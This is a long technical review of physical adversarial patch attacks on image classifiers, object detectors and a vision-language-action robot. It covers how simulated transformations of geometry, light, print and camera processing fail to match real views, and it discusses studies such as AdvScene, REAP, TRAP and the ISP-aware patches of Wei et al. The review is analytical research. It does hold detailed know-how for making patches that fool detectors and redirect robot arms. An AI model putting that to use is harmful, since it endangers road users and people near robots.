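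In another comparison from the same experiment, the effects of the components did not add up. Răduţoiu and colleagues took patches from a variant that optimizes for three cameras at once and grouped them by the objects used in optimization. They rendered these patches on a billboard at random angles and counted how often all three cameras detected the target.

Patches optimized on the billboard alone succeeded in 9% of cases. Adding the sign raised this to 13%, and adding the barrel as well lowered it to 10%. When rendered on a sign, patches optimized only on the billboard succeeded more often (22%) than those optimized only on the sign (15%). Each figure comes from 128 patches, 32 for each of four classes, so differences of 3 or 4 points could easily be chance.

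Răduţoiu and colleagues could have used the same design for a much stronger test of individual transformations. For each optional transformation, half of the ShapeShifter patches include it, and each of these has a counterpart that differs only in leaving it out. Comparing the 64 pairs per class would give the average effect of, say, sampling brightness across all the other choices, but they don't report that comparison. They also never switch off resizing and shifting. That would make sense if these were among the essential transformations, but it means the experiment provides no evidence on whether they are.

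### Random placement

Fendley and colleagues found position the easiest transformation to handle. As the earlier table shows, random placement did not lower success at the most salient places for target labels of medium difficulty, and it made little difference for the easiest and hardest labels. For the 15 easiest labels, specialized and randomly placed patches both succeeded 96% of the time at the most salient places. For the 15 hardest, specialized patches succeeded 47.5% of the time and randomly placed ones 42.7%, a small gap compared with the standard deviation among labels, which was 13 to 15 points.

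Fendley et al. and Lennon et al. both found that sampling a wider range of rotation angles lowers a patch's peak success. Fendley et al. describe random placement, by contrast, as a "lazy approach" that works.

The difference may come from the design of ResNet-50, a convolutional network that applies the same small filters at every position in the image. A shifted patch therefore produces nearly the same responses at its new position, so the gradients for different positions should be similar. The filters have no such symmetry for rotated patches. Neither group tested this explanation. It would apply less well to the vision transformers that *AdvScene* also attacks, because they cut the image into fixed squares and learn a separate signal for each square's position.

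The placement result has two limits. First, randomly placed patches did worse than the specialized patches at the least salient places, and the gap was wider for hard labels (23.8% against 49.7%) than for medium ones. Second, the specialized patches were also optimized at many positions, because each photograph has its own most salient place. The experiment therefore compares kinds of place and doesn't show what happens when an attacker leaves out shifts altogether. In *AdvScene*, whose default shifts are at most 12 pixels, success dropped clearly when the target moved to another part of the picture.

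### Comparing the studies

The studies attacked different systems and scored the patterns in different ways.

| Study | Task | What the experiment varied | Views used for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AdvScene* | targeted classification | groups of transformations | renderings of reconstructed scenes |
| Sava and colleagues | object detection | choice of transformations | several distances and angles |
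| Răduţoiu and colleagues | targeted detection | every combination of optional transformations | a screen seen by three cameras |
| Fendley and colleagues | targeted classification | position, rotation and size, separately | patches pasted into photographs |

*AdvScene* and Sava and colleagues agree that an attack needs certain transformations to succeed and that the benefit of adding others depends on distance. Their agreement is more informative because one studied classifiers and the other a detector. *AdvScene* identifies the essential transformations as geometric, and Lennon and colleagues' results on rotation are consistent with this. *AdvScene* and Sava and colleagues differ on how well the essential transformations work alone. In *AdvScene*'s renderings, geometric transformations alone nearly matched the full set across viewing angles, whereas Sava and colleagues found that their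 essential transformations did not ensure physical robustness. Neither study gives a rule for choosing the remaining transformations in a new situation.

Lighting is the largest gap. *AdvScene* varies the camera's position, direction and zoom during scoring but never the light, and it lists lighting, shadows and weather among the factors it leaves out. Its views therefore resemble the right-hand column of the first example, where sampling dim light could not have helped. *REAP* (2022), a benchmark that places patches on road signs in real driving photographs, switched the simulated changes on and off during scoring. For every class of sign, relighting the patch altered its effectiveness more than the geometric changes did.

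*REAP* and *AdvScene* are compatible because *REAP* changes the views used to test a finished patch, while *AdvScene* changes the views the attack samples to make it. A change that greatly affects a patch's performance in testing can matter very little when sampled during the attack. If dimming halves the effect of every pixel, for example, it weakens the patch but doesn't change which pattern works best, so sampling dim views gains nothing. Sampling different lighting helps when lighting changes which pattern is best, such as when strong light washes out pale colours or a coloured lamp removes the contrast between two inks.

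Finding out which transformations contribute to success would require patches made with each of the 16 combinations of four groups (geometry, light, blur and camera), scored in views that vary in light as well as position. For the 59 CO3D scenes in *AdvScene*, that would mean 944 patches. The renderer would also need a new component to vary the light, since a scene rebuilt from photographs keeps the lighting in those photographs, and simulated colour changes can differ considerably from real ones.

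## When the sampled geometry differs from the real view

Once a pattern is on a real object, the views depend on the cameras that pass it, and these views can differ from the sampled ones in three ways. Suppose an attack samples views of a road sign at angles up to 30° to either side, weights all angles equally, and pastes the pattern into photographs of the sign.

- Out-of-range conditions are views that the attack never samples, such as the same sign at 50°.
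- Wrong weights mean that the attack samples a view much more or less often than real cameras meet it. Most frames from an approaching car may show the sign within 5° of head-on, but the attack puts only a sixth of its draws there.
- Modelling errors mean that the attack simulates a view wrongly. It draws an angle of 25° but produces a picture that a camera at 25° would never record.

Widening the range brings in missing views, and reweighting corrects their shares. More draws can't fix a modelling error, because each draw repeats it.

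A symmetric range such as ±30° can include the wrong angles and weight them incorrectly. A car passes roadside signs on one side, so the signs turn away from its camera in only one direction. In 28 driving scenes from the Waymo dataset, *AdvScene* found several asymmetric success curves, where moving the camera one way from the starting view could weaken a patch more than moving it equally far the other way. An attack that samples both directions equally may take half its samples at angles that rarely occur when a car passes.

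### What success on the sampled distribution guarantees

Let $\theta$ stand for everything that varies between views, including noise, so that a finished pattern either succeeds or fails at each $\theta$. The sampling distribution $P$ has density $p$, and the deployment distribution $Q$ has density $q$. The total variation distance between them is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\int \lvert p(\theta) - q(\theta)\rvert \, d\theta$$

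The total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$ between the distribution of sampled views, $P$, and the distribution of real views, $Q$, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no views in common. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same set of views. The views in which the pattern succeeds are one such set, so the success rates on sampled and real views can differ by at most $\mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$.

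In the earlier example, a pattern succeeds in 96% of sampled views. If the attack never samples a fifth of real views and the rest follow the sampling distribution exactly, the distance is 0.2, so real success is at least 76%. Counting the sampled and missing views separately, as before, gives a slightly tighter range of 77% to 97%.

Wrong weights matter less if the attack samples every real view at least occasionally. If $q$ is never more than $r$ times $p$, the failure rate can grow at most $r$-fold. For a camera that approaches at constant speed while the attack samples apparent size uniformly, $r$ is 10, so a 4% failure rate could become at most 40%. The total variation distance is about 0.52, which on its own would allow a failure rate of 56%. The $r$-fold bound doesn't apply to conditions outside the sampled range, because $p$ is zero there.

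These limits assume that the simulated picture and the real one lead the model to the same answer. If they don't, the gap can grow by the share of real views in which the two outcomes disagree:

$$\lvert \text{real success} - \text{sampled success} \rvert \le \mathrm{TV}(P, Q) + D$$

Here $D$ is the probability, over $Q$, that the pattern succeeds in the simulation of a view but fails in reality, or the reverse. In the example, a $D$ of 10% would lower the guaranteed success rate from 76% to 66%.

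The limits apply to success rates, which lie between 0 and 1, but not to the average log-probability that the attack optimizes, because a single very bad view can lower that average by any amount. The attacker can't compute the limits before deployment, because $Q$ and $D$ are unknown, but can use them to identify which measurements would reduce the uncertainty.

### How much patches lose outside the range

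The worst case assumes that a pattern fails in every view the attack left out. We can check this assumption against the results of Lennon and colleagues, who optimized patches over part of a range and tested them over all of it. They gave each flat patch a position and orientation in space, projected it through a simulated camera with a 60° field of view, and inserted the projected image into photographs. They tested each patch on 320 images at each of 60 settings across the test range. The same simulator produced the optimization and test views, so the losses in effectiveness come from the restricted optimization range, not from modelling errors.

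The averages show that patches often work beyond the sampled range. For the five easiest target labels, patches optimized for in-plane rotations of ±45° succeeded in 49% of views over the full circle. The sampled range is a quarter of the circle, so it accounts for at most 25 of those 49 points. The other 24 must come from the remaining three-quarters, which means the patches succeeded in at least 32% of views there. The same calculation for patches optimized for turns of up to ±20° away from the camera gives a success rate of at least 27% outside that range.

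That spillover depends heavily on the target label. For the five labels of medium difficulty, the corresponding minimums are 13% and 15%. For the hardest five, the averages were 4% for rotation and 9% for turn, too low to imply a minimum above zero. An evaluator who has measured spillover for an easy label therefore can't assume it occurs for another.

Sampling a view doesn't guarantee success in it either. Lennon and colleagues found that patches did better at close range than at long range even within the same sampled interval, so the score depends on how the test weights each distance. Patches turned more than about 60° away from the camera failed almost regardless of distance. Lennon and colleagues contrast this cutoff with the 2020 study by Fendley and colleagues, which changed patches only within the image plane and so couldn't reveal such a limit.

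### Pasting a flat patch into the picture

The most common geometric modelling error is treating the patch as a flat overlay. Many attacks rotate, scale and shift the patch in the image plane and paste it onto the object. A real patch looks narrower as its surface turns away from the camera, but these operations don't reproduce that narrowing, so the patch stays fully legible in every sample.

For a flat patch at distance $d$ that turns by an angle $\theta$ about a vertical line through its centre, a simple camera model gives the exact distortion. A point at horizontal position $u$ and height $v$ on the patch appears in the image at

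$$x = \frac{f\,u\cos\theta}{d + u\sin\theta}, \qquad y = \frac{f\,v}{d + u\sin\theta}$$

where $f$ is the camera's focal length. The factor $\cos\theta$ does most of the narrowing, and the denominator shrinks the far side.

The error depends on distance. From 1 metre away, a patch half a metre wide that has turned by 60° appears 52% as wide as it does head-on, and its near edge appears 1.55 times as tall as its far edge. From 10 metres away, it appears 50% as wide, but the edges differ in height by only 4%. An affine transformation can narrow the patch but keeps both edges the same height, so it is almost exact at 10 metres but gets the edge heights wrong at 1 metre. Rotation and uniform scaling get the width wrong at both distances.

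### AdvScene's check against photographs

*AdvScene* measures how this error affects attack success. Its physical test uses seven scenes, each with one object: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. For each scene, the researchers photographed the clean object, built a reconstruction and optimized a targeted patch against a vision transformer. They then printed the patch, attached it to the object and photographed it from many positions, taking an average of about 305 images per scene.

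They estimated the camera's position for each photograph and simulated the same view in two ways. The first warped the flat patch and pasted it onto a rendering of the clean scene. The second embedded the patch in the reconstruction, on a plane fitted to the object's front surface, so that it turned with the object. Both used the same patch and clean scene, so the differences between them come from how they handled the patch.

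| Distance | Angle | Photographs | Pasted patch | Patch in the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 1 m | under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| under 1 m | over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1–3 m | under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1–3 m | over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| over 3 m | under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
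| over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| all | all | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

In close views beyond 45°, the attack succeeded in 60% of views with a pasted patch but in only 0.19% with a printed one. *AdvScene* attributes the gap to the pasted patch keeping a front-facing appearance that a real patch loses. A rate of 0.19% requires at least about 500 photographs, but photographs of one object from neighbouring positions are not independent, and these may come from only two or three of the seven scenes.

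Foreshortening can't be the whole explanation, because the printed patches succeeded in 67% of photographs taken at 1 to 3 metres and beyond 45°, the highest rate in the table. Perspective distortion is stronger close up, which may account for part of the difference. The objects and patches may also differ between rows. The paper doesn't break down the results by scene, so the table shows that a pasted patch can be badly wrong, but not the angle at which this begins.

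Most of the error cancels out in the overall figures because some rows are too high and others too low. The pasted patch underestimated success in six rows and greatly overestimated it in two. Its overall rate was 6.5 points too high, but its average absolute gap per row, weighting rows equally, was 19 points. The reconstruction's overall rate was 0.7 points too high, which *AdvScene* reports as 99.30% consistency, but its average gap per row was 6 points.

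The reconstruction was least accurate beyond 3 metres, where it overestimated success. *AdvScene* suggests that errors in the reconstruction and in the estimated camera position matter more when the object covers few pixels. At that distance, the pasted patch underestimated success by 11 and 12 points, so it was closer to the photographs in both rows. *AdvScene* therefore focuses its later analysis on near and medium distances.

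The consistency score compares success rates, so even a perfect match in every row would not show that the simulation and photographs agree on individual views. If a patch succeeds in 45 of 100 simulated views and in photographs of 45 different views, the score is perfect although the outcomes disagree in 90 views. The quantity $D$ in the bound counts those disagreements. *AdvScene* has a rendering for each photograph, so the same data could be used to estimate $D$ for each row.

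### Mapping the surface to the picture with a homography

For a flat surface, an attacker can remove this modelling error with a homography, a mapping from one plane to another as a camera sees it. It takes a point $(u, v)$ on the patch to a point $(x, y)$ in the image through a 3-by-3 matrix $H$:

$$x = \frac{h_{11}u + h_{12}v + h_{13}}{h_{31}u + h_{32}v + h_{33}}, \qquad y = \frac{h_{21}u + h_{22}v + h_{23}}{h_{31}u + h_{32}v + h_{33}}$$

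Multiplying all nine entries of the matrix by the same nonzero number does not change the mapping, so the matrix has eight free values. Each pair of matching points gives two equations, so four pairs determine $H$ if no three of the points lie on a line. If $h_{31}$ and $h_{32}$ are zero, the mapping is affine. The turned patch in the earlier example is a special case of this formula.

*TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a printed patch that lies on a table in front of a robot arm. The arm is controlled by a vision-language-action model, which uses camera images and a written instruction to form an intermediate plan and then produce movements. The attack changes the plan so that the robot picks up a different object from the one the user named. A homography maps the printed pattern from the tabletop to the camera image, and EOT adds random transformations.

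Tests of the patch on a real arm used a model called GraspVLA, with the instruction "pick up carrot" and a knife as the attacker's target. In 15 trials with an uncovered 20-centimetre square patch, the plan changed for at least one step in 13 trials, and the robot completed the attacker's task in 5. With a larger patch used as a tablecloth under the objects, two versions made by different optimization methods succeeded in 19 and 17 of 50 trials.

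The results don't show how much the homography contributed, because every physical trial used both the homography and colour calibration. The patches for GraspVLA succeeded in 76% of simulated trials, but those trials used different objects and scenes from the physical ones, so the difference in success rate can't be attributed to modelling error alone.

The failures suggest that mapping a flat surface correctly still leaves other mismatches. Huang and colleagues found that the patch weakened when the camera images differed greatly from those used in optimization, especially when the arm made large movements. The arm was in view, so its own motion changed the images beyond what the optimization had covered. They also saw the model place its predicted target box over the patch, which a better geometric mapping wouldn't prevent.

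Objects covering the patch are another condition outside the sampled range. In simulation, covering 10% of the patch at its edge reduced attack success against GraspVLA to 8.6%, and covering 10% at its centre reduced it to zero. Against InstructVLA, success was 62.9% and 20.0%, respectively. Huang and colleagues suggest adding occlusion to the optimization but don't test this. The tablecloth patches still worked in about a third of trials with objects on top, but they were larger, so the comparison doesn't show how much of a patch can be covered before the attack fails.

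### Views measured from real road signs

Sampling homographies from unrealistic camera positions would again give views the wrong weights. *REAP* takes the positions from photographs. It contains 14,651 signs in 8,433 street images from the Mapillary Vistas dataset, and each sign has its own mapping from a flat patch to the photographed surface. Software traces the sign's outline, fits a polygon or an ellipse, and picks four reference points that determine the homography. Triangular signs give only three points, which are enough for an affine mapping but not for perspective. The researchers checked the annotations by hand.

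They compared this method with simpler ones on 44 pairs of photographs of real signs, with and without a printed patch. The average error in the patch's corner positions was 1.72 for shifting and scaling alone, 1.35 for an affine mapping and 1.13 for the full perspective mapping. The improvement from affine to perspective is modest compared with the standard deviations across samples, which were 0.49 and 0.41. This is plausible if most of the signs were far enough away for perspective to matter little. The test is also a weaker check than *AdvScene*'s comparison of success rates, because it measured the patch's position and brightness, not whether the patch changed a detector's output.

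*REAP* then compared attacks on measured views with attacks on a synthetic benchmark of the kind common in earlier work. The synthetic benchmark places a clean drawing of a sign at a random position on a background photograph and rotates it by up to 15°. The researchers optimized and tested each patch in the same setting, using a simplified version of the benchmark with 11 sign classes. The table gives the share of the signs detected without a patch that the detector missed or mislabelled with one.

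| Detector | Small patch, synthetic | Small patch, measured | Large patch, synthetic | Large patch, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100.0% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |

The synthetic test overestimated success by 29 to 50 points for the small patch (a 10-inch square) and by 13 to 18 points for the large one (two 10-by-20-inch rectangles). As in the linear model, a pattern with a larger margin loses less when conditions become harder. *REAP* also found no clear relation between the two tests' results across sign classes, so an evaluator can't correct a synthetic score by subtracting a fixed amount.

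Geometry explains only part of these gaps. The measured version also uses real signs and adjusts the patch to the light in each photograph. In a separate comparison, leaving out the light adjustment raised attack success by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN.

Another experiment in *REAP* comes closer to showing what an attacker gains from sampling measured views. It compares small patches optimized on synthetic signs with ones optimized on measured views, testing both on the measured signs. The three detectors had been trained on attacked images to resist patches. Patches from measured views succeeded more often against Faster R-CNN (5.1% against 2.7%) and YOLOF (17.7% against 12.2%), while both kinds almost never worked against DINO. These gains of 2 to 6 points are much smaller than the gaps between the two tests. However, the attack had only 50 measured images per class to work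 with, and the detectors resisted most patches.

Measured distributions have their own bias. Mapillary Vistas contains photographs that people chose to take, not every frame a particular car would record as it approached a sign, so an attacker targeting that car would still have to reweight the photographs.

### Three-dimensional rendering and several cameras

Rendering can model curved surfaces, which a single homography can't. Răduţoiu and colleagues sampled camera positions up to 35° sideways and 20° up or down in their rendered alternative to ShapeShifter. At every step, their three-camera version renders each object from a central camera and from two others placed a random but equal distance to its left and right.

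To test patches at an angle, they rendered each one on an object at small random rotations, showed the picture on a screen, and photographed it with their three webcams. An attack counted as strong if the detector reported the target class in all three cameras' photos. The table gives the share of strong attacks, averaged over the four target classes.

| Object in the test | Flat transformations | Rendered objects | Rendered for three cameras |
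|---|---|---|---|
| Billboard | 2.5% | 5.3% | 9.3% |
| Sign | 8.1% | 11.1% | 16.5% |
| T-shirt | 1.9% | 3.3% | 4.6% |

Patches optimized with flat transformations weakened most when they no longer faced the cameras. ShapeShifter patches with the target "person" were strong in 48% of cases when shown directly on the screen, but in only 3% when rendered on a turned billboard. For the target "car", the rate fell from 37% to 7%. Because the billboard is flat, the loss comes from the changed view, not from bending of the patch. Using rendering during optimization helped on average in all three rows, but most patches still failed. The gains were smallest on the T-shirt, the only object not included in the optimization.

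The three-camera version's advantage may come from wider sideways coverage, or from averaging three images per step, which makes the gradient less noisy, rather than from fooling three cameras at once. If the attack adds up the losses from the three images, which the paper doesn't specify, the expected total is the sum of the three separate expectations, so sampling one image at a time from the same spread of positions would give the same objective. An objective that rewards success only when all three cameras fail together would be different, because it would give no reward to a patch that fools two cameras in every scene but never the third.

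The three-camera version performed best with only 13 passes through the data, fewer than the other two, but it used three images per step, so the amount of optimization is hard to compare. A renderer also produced the angled test views, so the comparison included no real cloth or real curved surfaces. The test therefore shows that rendering reduces out-of-range losses, but it gives little evidence about the modelling errors that rendering introduces.

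### Reconstructed scenes inside the optimization

A generic barrel or billboard may not resemble the attacker's actual object. Räduţoiu and colleagues cite work by Mathov, Rokach and Elovici, who built a 3D replica of the test environment, projected the patch onto an object in it during optimization, then printed the patch and tested it with a moving camera.

*R-PGA* (2026) replaces the hand-built model with a reconstruction from photographs. It generates adversarial camouflage using 3D Gaussian splatting, the blob-based method that *AdvScene* uses for evaluation. Each blob's colour can change with the viewing direction. The renderer is differentiable, so an attack can sample random camera positions as its transformations.

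This approach keeps the object, its surroundings and the perspective consistent in every draw. The attacker still has to choose which camera positions to sample and how often. The attacker also has to limit changes to the direction-dependent colours, because otherwise the attack could give the surface a different pattern for every viewpoint, which ordinary ink cannot reproduce.

*AdvScene* optimized its patches on flat images and used the reconstruction only to measure them, so its physical check doesn't show how well patches optimized inside a reconstruction would survive printing. Optimizing inside a reconstruction selects patterns that work in the renderer, including any that exploit its flaws, so the modelling error could be larger than the gaps in *AdvScene*'s table. The attack would be most likely to exploit errors beyond 3 metres, where the renderer already makes patches look more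 effective than they are. To measure the effect, researchers could optimize one set of patches on flat images and another in the reconstruction, print both, and compare each set's rendered and photographed success.

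## When the sampled light, colour and camera differ from the real ones

A simulation can show a pattern at the right angle and distance but in the wrong colours. A colour in the attacker's file passes through a printer, paper, light, a lens, a sensor and the camera's software before it reaches the model, and every stage changes it. Many EOT attacks represent this whole path with some noise and two random numbers, a brightness factor that multiplies every pixel value and a contrast factor that scales every value's difference from the average. Both factors treat all colours alike, but most of the real stages affect some colours more than others.

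### From the file to the paper

A printer's gamut is the set of colours its inks can produce. When a file contains a colour outside the gamut, the printer substitutes one inside it, so two vivid greens can come out as the same duller green. Scaling brightness or contrast would keep the two greens different, so the attack may rely on a difference that disappears in print.

Many attacks avoid such colours instead of simulating the substitution. They add the non-printability score, a penalty that goes back to Sharif and colleagues' eyeglass frames. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) gives it as

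$$L_{\text{NPS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} \lvert p_{i,j} - c_{\text{print}} \rvert$$

where $p_{i,j}$ is the colour of a patch pixel, $N$ is the number of pixels and $c_{\text{print}}$ is a colour from a list that the printer can produce, presumably the nearest one. The penalty moves the pattern into the gamut, but it doesn't correct errors inside it. If the printer turns every 0.5 into 0.4, the attack still optimizes for 0.5.

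A limited palette may also have a benefit. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) restricts decals for vehicles photographed from almost directly above to measured ink colours. It suggests that printable palettes, being less colourful and less finely detailed, push the optimization towards structure that survives. The evidence is mixed, because with three random seeds the result was unresolved for two of the attacked models and reversed for another. The physical test used printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles. The upper bound on the success rate from the photographs was 13.3%, above the simulated rate of 12.1%, so the sample was too small to show whether printing weakened the attack.

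Printing on paper also narrows the range of brightness. If black ink reflects 5% of the light and white paper 85%, a value $v$ between 0 and 1 becomes $0.05 + 0.80v$. A contrast factor and an added constant describe this well, but they don't describe glare, which washes out only the part of a glossy print that reflects a lamp towards the camera. Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, photographed a patch on ordinary paper in daylight and found its colours less saturated and its edges less sharp than in the digital file. A contrast factor can make the colours paler, but it doesn't blur the edges.

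### From the paper to the sensor

The raw value that a sensor records in colour channel $k$ (red, green or blue) is

$$c_k = \int L(\lambda)\, R(\lambda)\, S_k(\lambda)\, d\lambda$$

where $L$ is the strength of the light at wavelength $\lambda$, $R$ is the share that the ink reflects and $S_k$ is the sensor's sensitivity. Dimming a lamp multiplies $L$ by a constant, so it multiplies all three channels by that constant, exactly as a brightness factor does.

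The brightness factor usually multiplies stored pixel values, which are roughly proportional to light intensity raised to the power 1/2.2. Halving the light therefore multiplies a stored value by about 0.73. Athalye and colleagues sampled factors from 0.5 to 2.0 for printed objects, a fourfold range of pixel values. If their textures use this encoding, that corresponds to about a 21-fold range of light.

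Coloured light causes a larger error. Suppose a patch has a red area with channel values (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) next to a yellow area with (0.8, 0.8, 0.2). A reddish lamp that leaves the red channel unchanged and cuts green and blue to a tenth turns them into (0.8, 0.02, 0.02) and (0.8, 0.08, 0.02). The difference in green shrinks from 0.6 to 0.06, and the boundary almost disappears. A digital hue shift of 120° swaps the channels, giving (0.2, 0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8, 0.8). The difference is still 0.6, so sampling hue shifts does not reproduce the loss of contrast that the lamp causes.

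Separate random factors for the three colour channels can imitate a lamp that scales each channel by a different amount. But two inks with the same channel values in daylight may reflect different wavelengths and look different under an LED. No function of the three values can reproduce that difference.

*PhyCamo* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulates changes of light on a vehicle's camouflage by using a single random number to alter the image's brightness channel in HSV, a colour space that separates hue, saturation and brightness. Hue and saturation stay the same. In the paper's formulas, the attack also applies this change to the background photograph before pasting in the rendered vehicle, so at that step the camouflage doesn't darken with its surroundings.

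The lens blurs the picture, which removes fine detail that scaling brightness and contrast would keep. The sensor adds noise, and in an overexposed picture it clips different pale colours to the same maximum value.

### The camera's own processing

The camera's image signal processor (ISP) converts the raw measurements into a picture. During this process, automatic white balance estimates the colour of the light from the scene and rescales the colour channels to compensate. The same patch can therefore have different colours in the picture when it is in front of a red wall and when it is on grass, and a patch that fills much of the picture can affect the estimate itself. Multiplying each channel by a random factor can cover the size of these shifts, but attacks usually draw the factors without regard to the background.

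The tone curve brightens shadows and compresses highlights. If the curve is a square root, the difference between 0.1 and 0.2 grows to 0.13, while the difference between 0.8 and 0.9 shrinks to 0.05. A single contrast factor scales both differences equally.

Sharpening exaggerates edges, and noise reduction smooths away faint texture. JPEG compression discards fine detail in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and often stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness. Each pixel's result depends on its neighbours, so an operation that treats each pixel separately cannot reproduce these steps.

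### Printed patches against YOLO detectors

Schack and colleagues tested how much these differences matter by changing conditions physically and then simulating the changes on a computer. They used two existing kinds of patch. The "global" patch, optimized for the YOLOv3 detector, suppresses detections across a scene without covering the objects. The "local" patch, for YOLOv5, has to overlap the object it hides. They used a webcam with fixed exposure to film an indoor scene containing a bottle, a cup, a potted plant, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person, lit by a lamp with adjustable colour. They repeated the brightness and hue tests with a second webcam.

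The metric for the global patch was mean average precision (mAP), which falls when the patch works. The table summarizes the patch's behaviour, with axes relative to the camera.

| Change | Simulated | Physical |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation around the x or y axis | works within about ±40° | works within about ±40° |
| Rotation around the z axis | fails beyond 20° | fails beyond 20° |
| Larger patch | stronger | stronger |
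| Dimmer light | little effect | little effect |
| Brighter light | little effect | fails when the picture is overexposed |
| Change of hue | slight disturbances at 150–200° | fails at 200–300° |

The geometric results agree on where the patch works, but the digital patch was stronger throughout. In the brightness test, the physical patch had no effect in overexposed pictures. Many cameras adjust their exposure automatically, which would avoid some of this loss, but Schack and colleagues fixed the exposure because overexposure is common in uses such as driving.

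The hues in the last row are positions on a colour wheel, where 200° to 300° runs roughly from blue to magenta. Without the patch, the detector performed consistently under every lamp colour. Schack and colleagues suggest that the patch may have failed because COCO, the dataset used for both the detector and the patch, has too few red and violet images. Another possible cause is lost contrast between the inks, as in the red-lamp example. They didn't test either explanation.

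They also used a small neural network to look for the digital settings that best matched each coloured lamp. The network took a photograph of the lit scene and predicted factors for brightness, contrast, hue and saturation, which they applied to a photograph taken in natural light. Even a single coloured lamp required all four changes. In one matched example, mAP was 0.40 under the real lamp and 0.14 in the imitation, which they report as a discrepancy of about 64%. That figure comes from one pair of pictures and is not an average.

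The average error of the matched pictures was 0.53. If this is in the standardized units of the network's input images, the four factors left about half of the variation unexplained. Schack and colleagues conclude that colour transformations alone can't fully capture the lamp's effect. The physics supports this conclusion, but their dataset had only 28 images, 23 for training, so the network may also have predicted the factors poorly. Searching directly for the four factors that best match each photograph would show how much of the error remains even with the best factors.

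Fading in print may not explain much of the physical patch's weakness. When Schack and colleagues pasted in a "straightforward imitation" of the physical patch, it performed about as well as the original file at the same position. Reducing the number of colours in the picture also affected both versions almost identically.

The local patch results, which the workshop version of the study leaves out, show how hard it is to generalize about light. As the light rose from 6 to 61 lux, the detector's confidence fell from 0.54 to 0.01 for the person and from 0.26 to 0 for the bottle, so the patch worked better on both in brighter light. But for the tennis racket, confidence rose from 0 to 0.71. Schack and colleagues describe the hue results as very similar to those for the global patch, but the local patch hid the plant best at 248°, in the middle of the range where the global patch failed. They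 don't list the detector's confidence for the unpatched objects at each setting, so some of these changes may come from the light's effect on the detector.

These tests cover one indoor scene, ordinary paper and two patches. The patches came from earlier methods, and the only transformation reported for their optimization is random rotation, for the global patch. The tests therefore show how simulated and real colour changes differ, but not how well a patch would survive coloured light if the attack had sampled such light during optimization.

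### One scene and six cameras

The camera can matter even when the print and the light stay the same. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, photographed people with and without patches using a Sony camera, a Canon camera and four phones. The YOLOv5 detector's confidence was stable across cameras for people without patches but varied considerably for people carrying them.

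Wei and colleagues respond by including the ISP in the optimization. A conventional ISP has no usable derivative, so they trained a neural network to imitate one, using 2,270 pairs of images from an open-source ISP simulator. Six adjustable parameters control the network's colour, tone and noise reduction. The attack passes the patch through this network and pastes the result into a photograph.

An EOT attack would draw the six parameters at random. Wei and colleagues instead search for the settings that weaken the patch most:

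$$\max_{P} \; \min_{\Theta} \; L\big(g(I, f_{\text{ISP}}(P; \Theta))\big)$$

Here $P$ is the patch, $\Theta$ holds the ISP parameters, $f_{\text{ISP}}$ is the imitation ISP, $I$ is the photograph, $g$ is the detector and $L$ measures the detector's error. The optimization alternates between 20 steps that improve the patch with the camera settings fixed and 20 steps that change the settings to help the detector.

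The table compares the full method with a version without the ISP and a version that draws the ISP parameters at random. It gives the percentage of photographs in which each printed patch hid the person, with 20 photographs per camera. The first row is the 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues.

| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | 20 | 35 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 17.5 |
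| No ISP | 55 | 70 | 60 | 75 | 85 | 75 | 70.0 |
| Random ISP parameters | 75 | 65 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 50 | 68.3 |
| Worst-case ISP parameters | 95 | 95 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 95 | 95.8 |

Randomly sampling camera settings did not raise attack success on average, while the worst-case search raised it by 26 percentage points. One explanation is that an average can hide a few camera settings that defeat the patch, whereas the search repeatedly selects them. The search may also have produced a stronger patch in general. On digital test images without any simulated ISP, the detector's average precision was 52.8% against the patch made with no ISP and only 37.7% against the full method's patch, so part of the gain does not come from handling camera differences.

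The success rates are weaker evidence for differences between cameras than they look. Even if a patch succeeded 70% of the time on every camera, its success rate over 20 independent photographs would have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The six rates in the "No ISP" row have a standard deviation of 11 points, so chance alone could explain their spread. In the example photographs for that patch, the detector found the person with a confidence of 0.92 on the Redmi and below 0.25 on the iPhone, but over all the photographs the patch worked more often on the Redmi. The examples show that confidence can change greatly between two pictures of the same scene, but not that the detector is reliably harder to fool on one phone.

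Camera processing can help a patch as well as harm it, so attackers can't assume that leaving it out of the simulation makes their estimates too optimistic. Wei and colleagues argue that ISP processing inherently weakens attacks, but their digital results don't support this. They tested eight kinds of patch and a random-noise control under four simulated ISP settings, and success was higher with the ISP than without it in 35 of the 36 comparisons. When they compressed the physical photographs as JPEGs, success rose from 70.0% to 90.8% for the patch made with no ISP, and fell only from 95.8% to 93.3% for the full method.

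The imitation ISP processes only the patch, so it can't reproduce a white balance that depends on the whole scene. Wei and colleagues also leave out exposure time, aperture and sensor sensitivity, which affect the overexposure that made Schack and colleagues' global patch fail.

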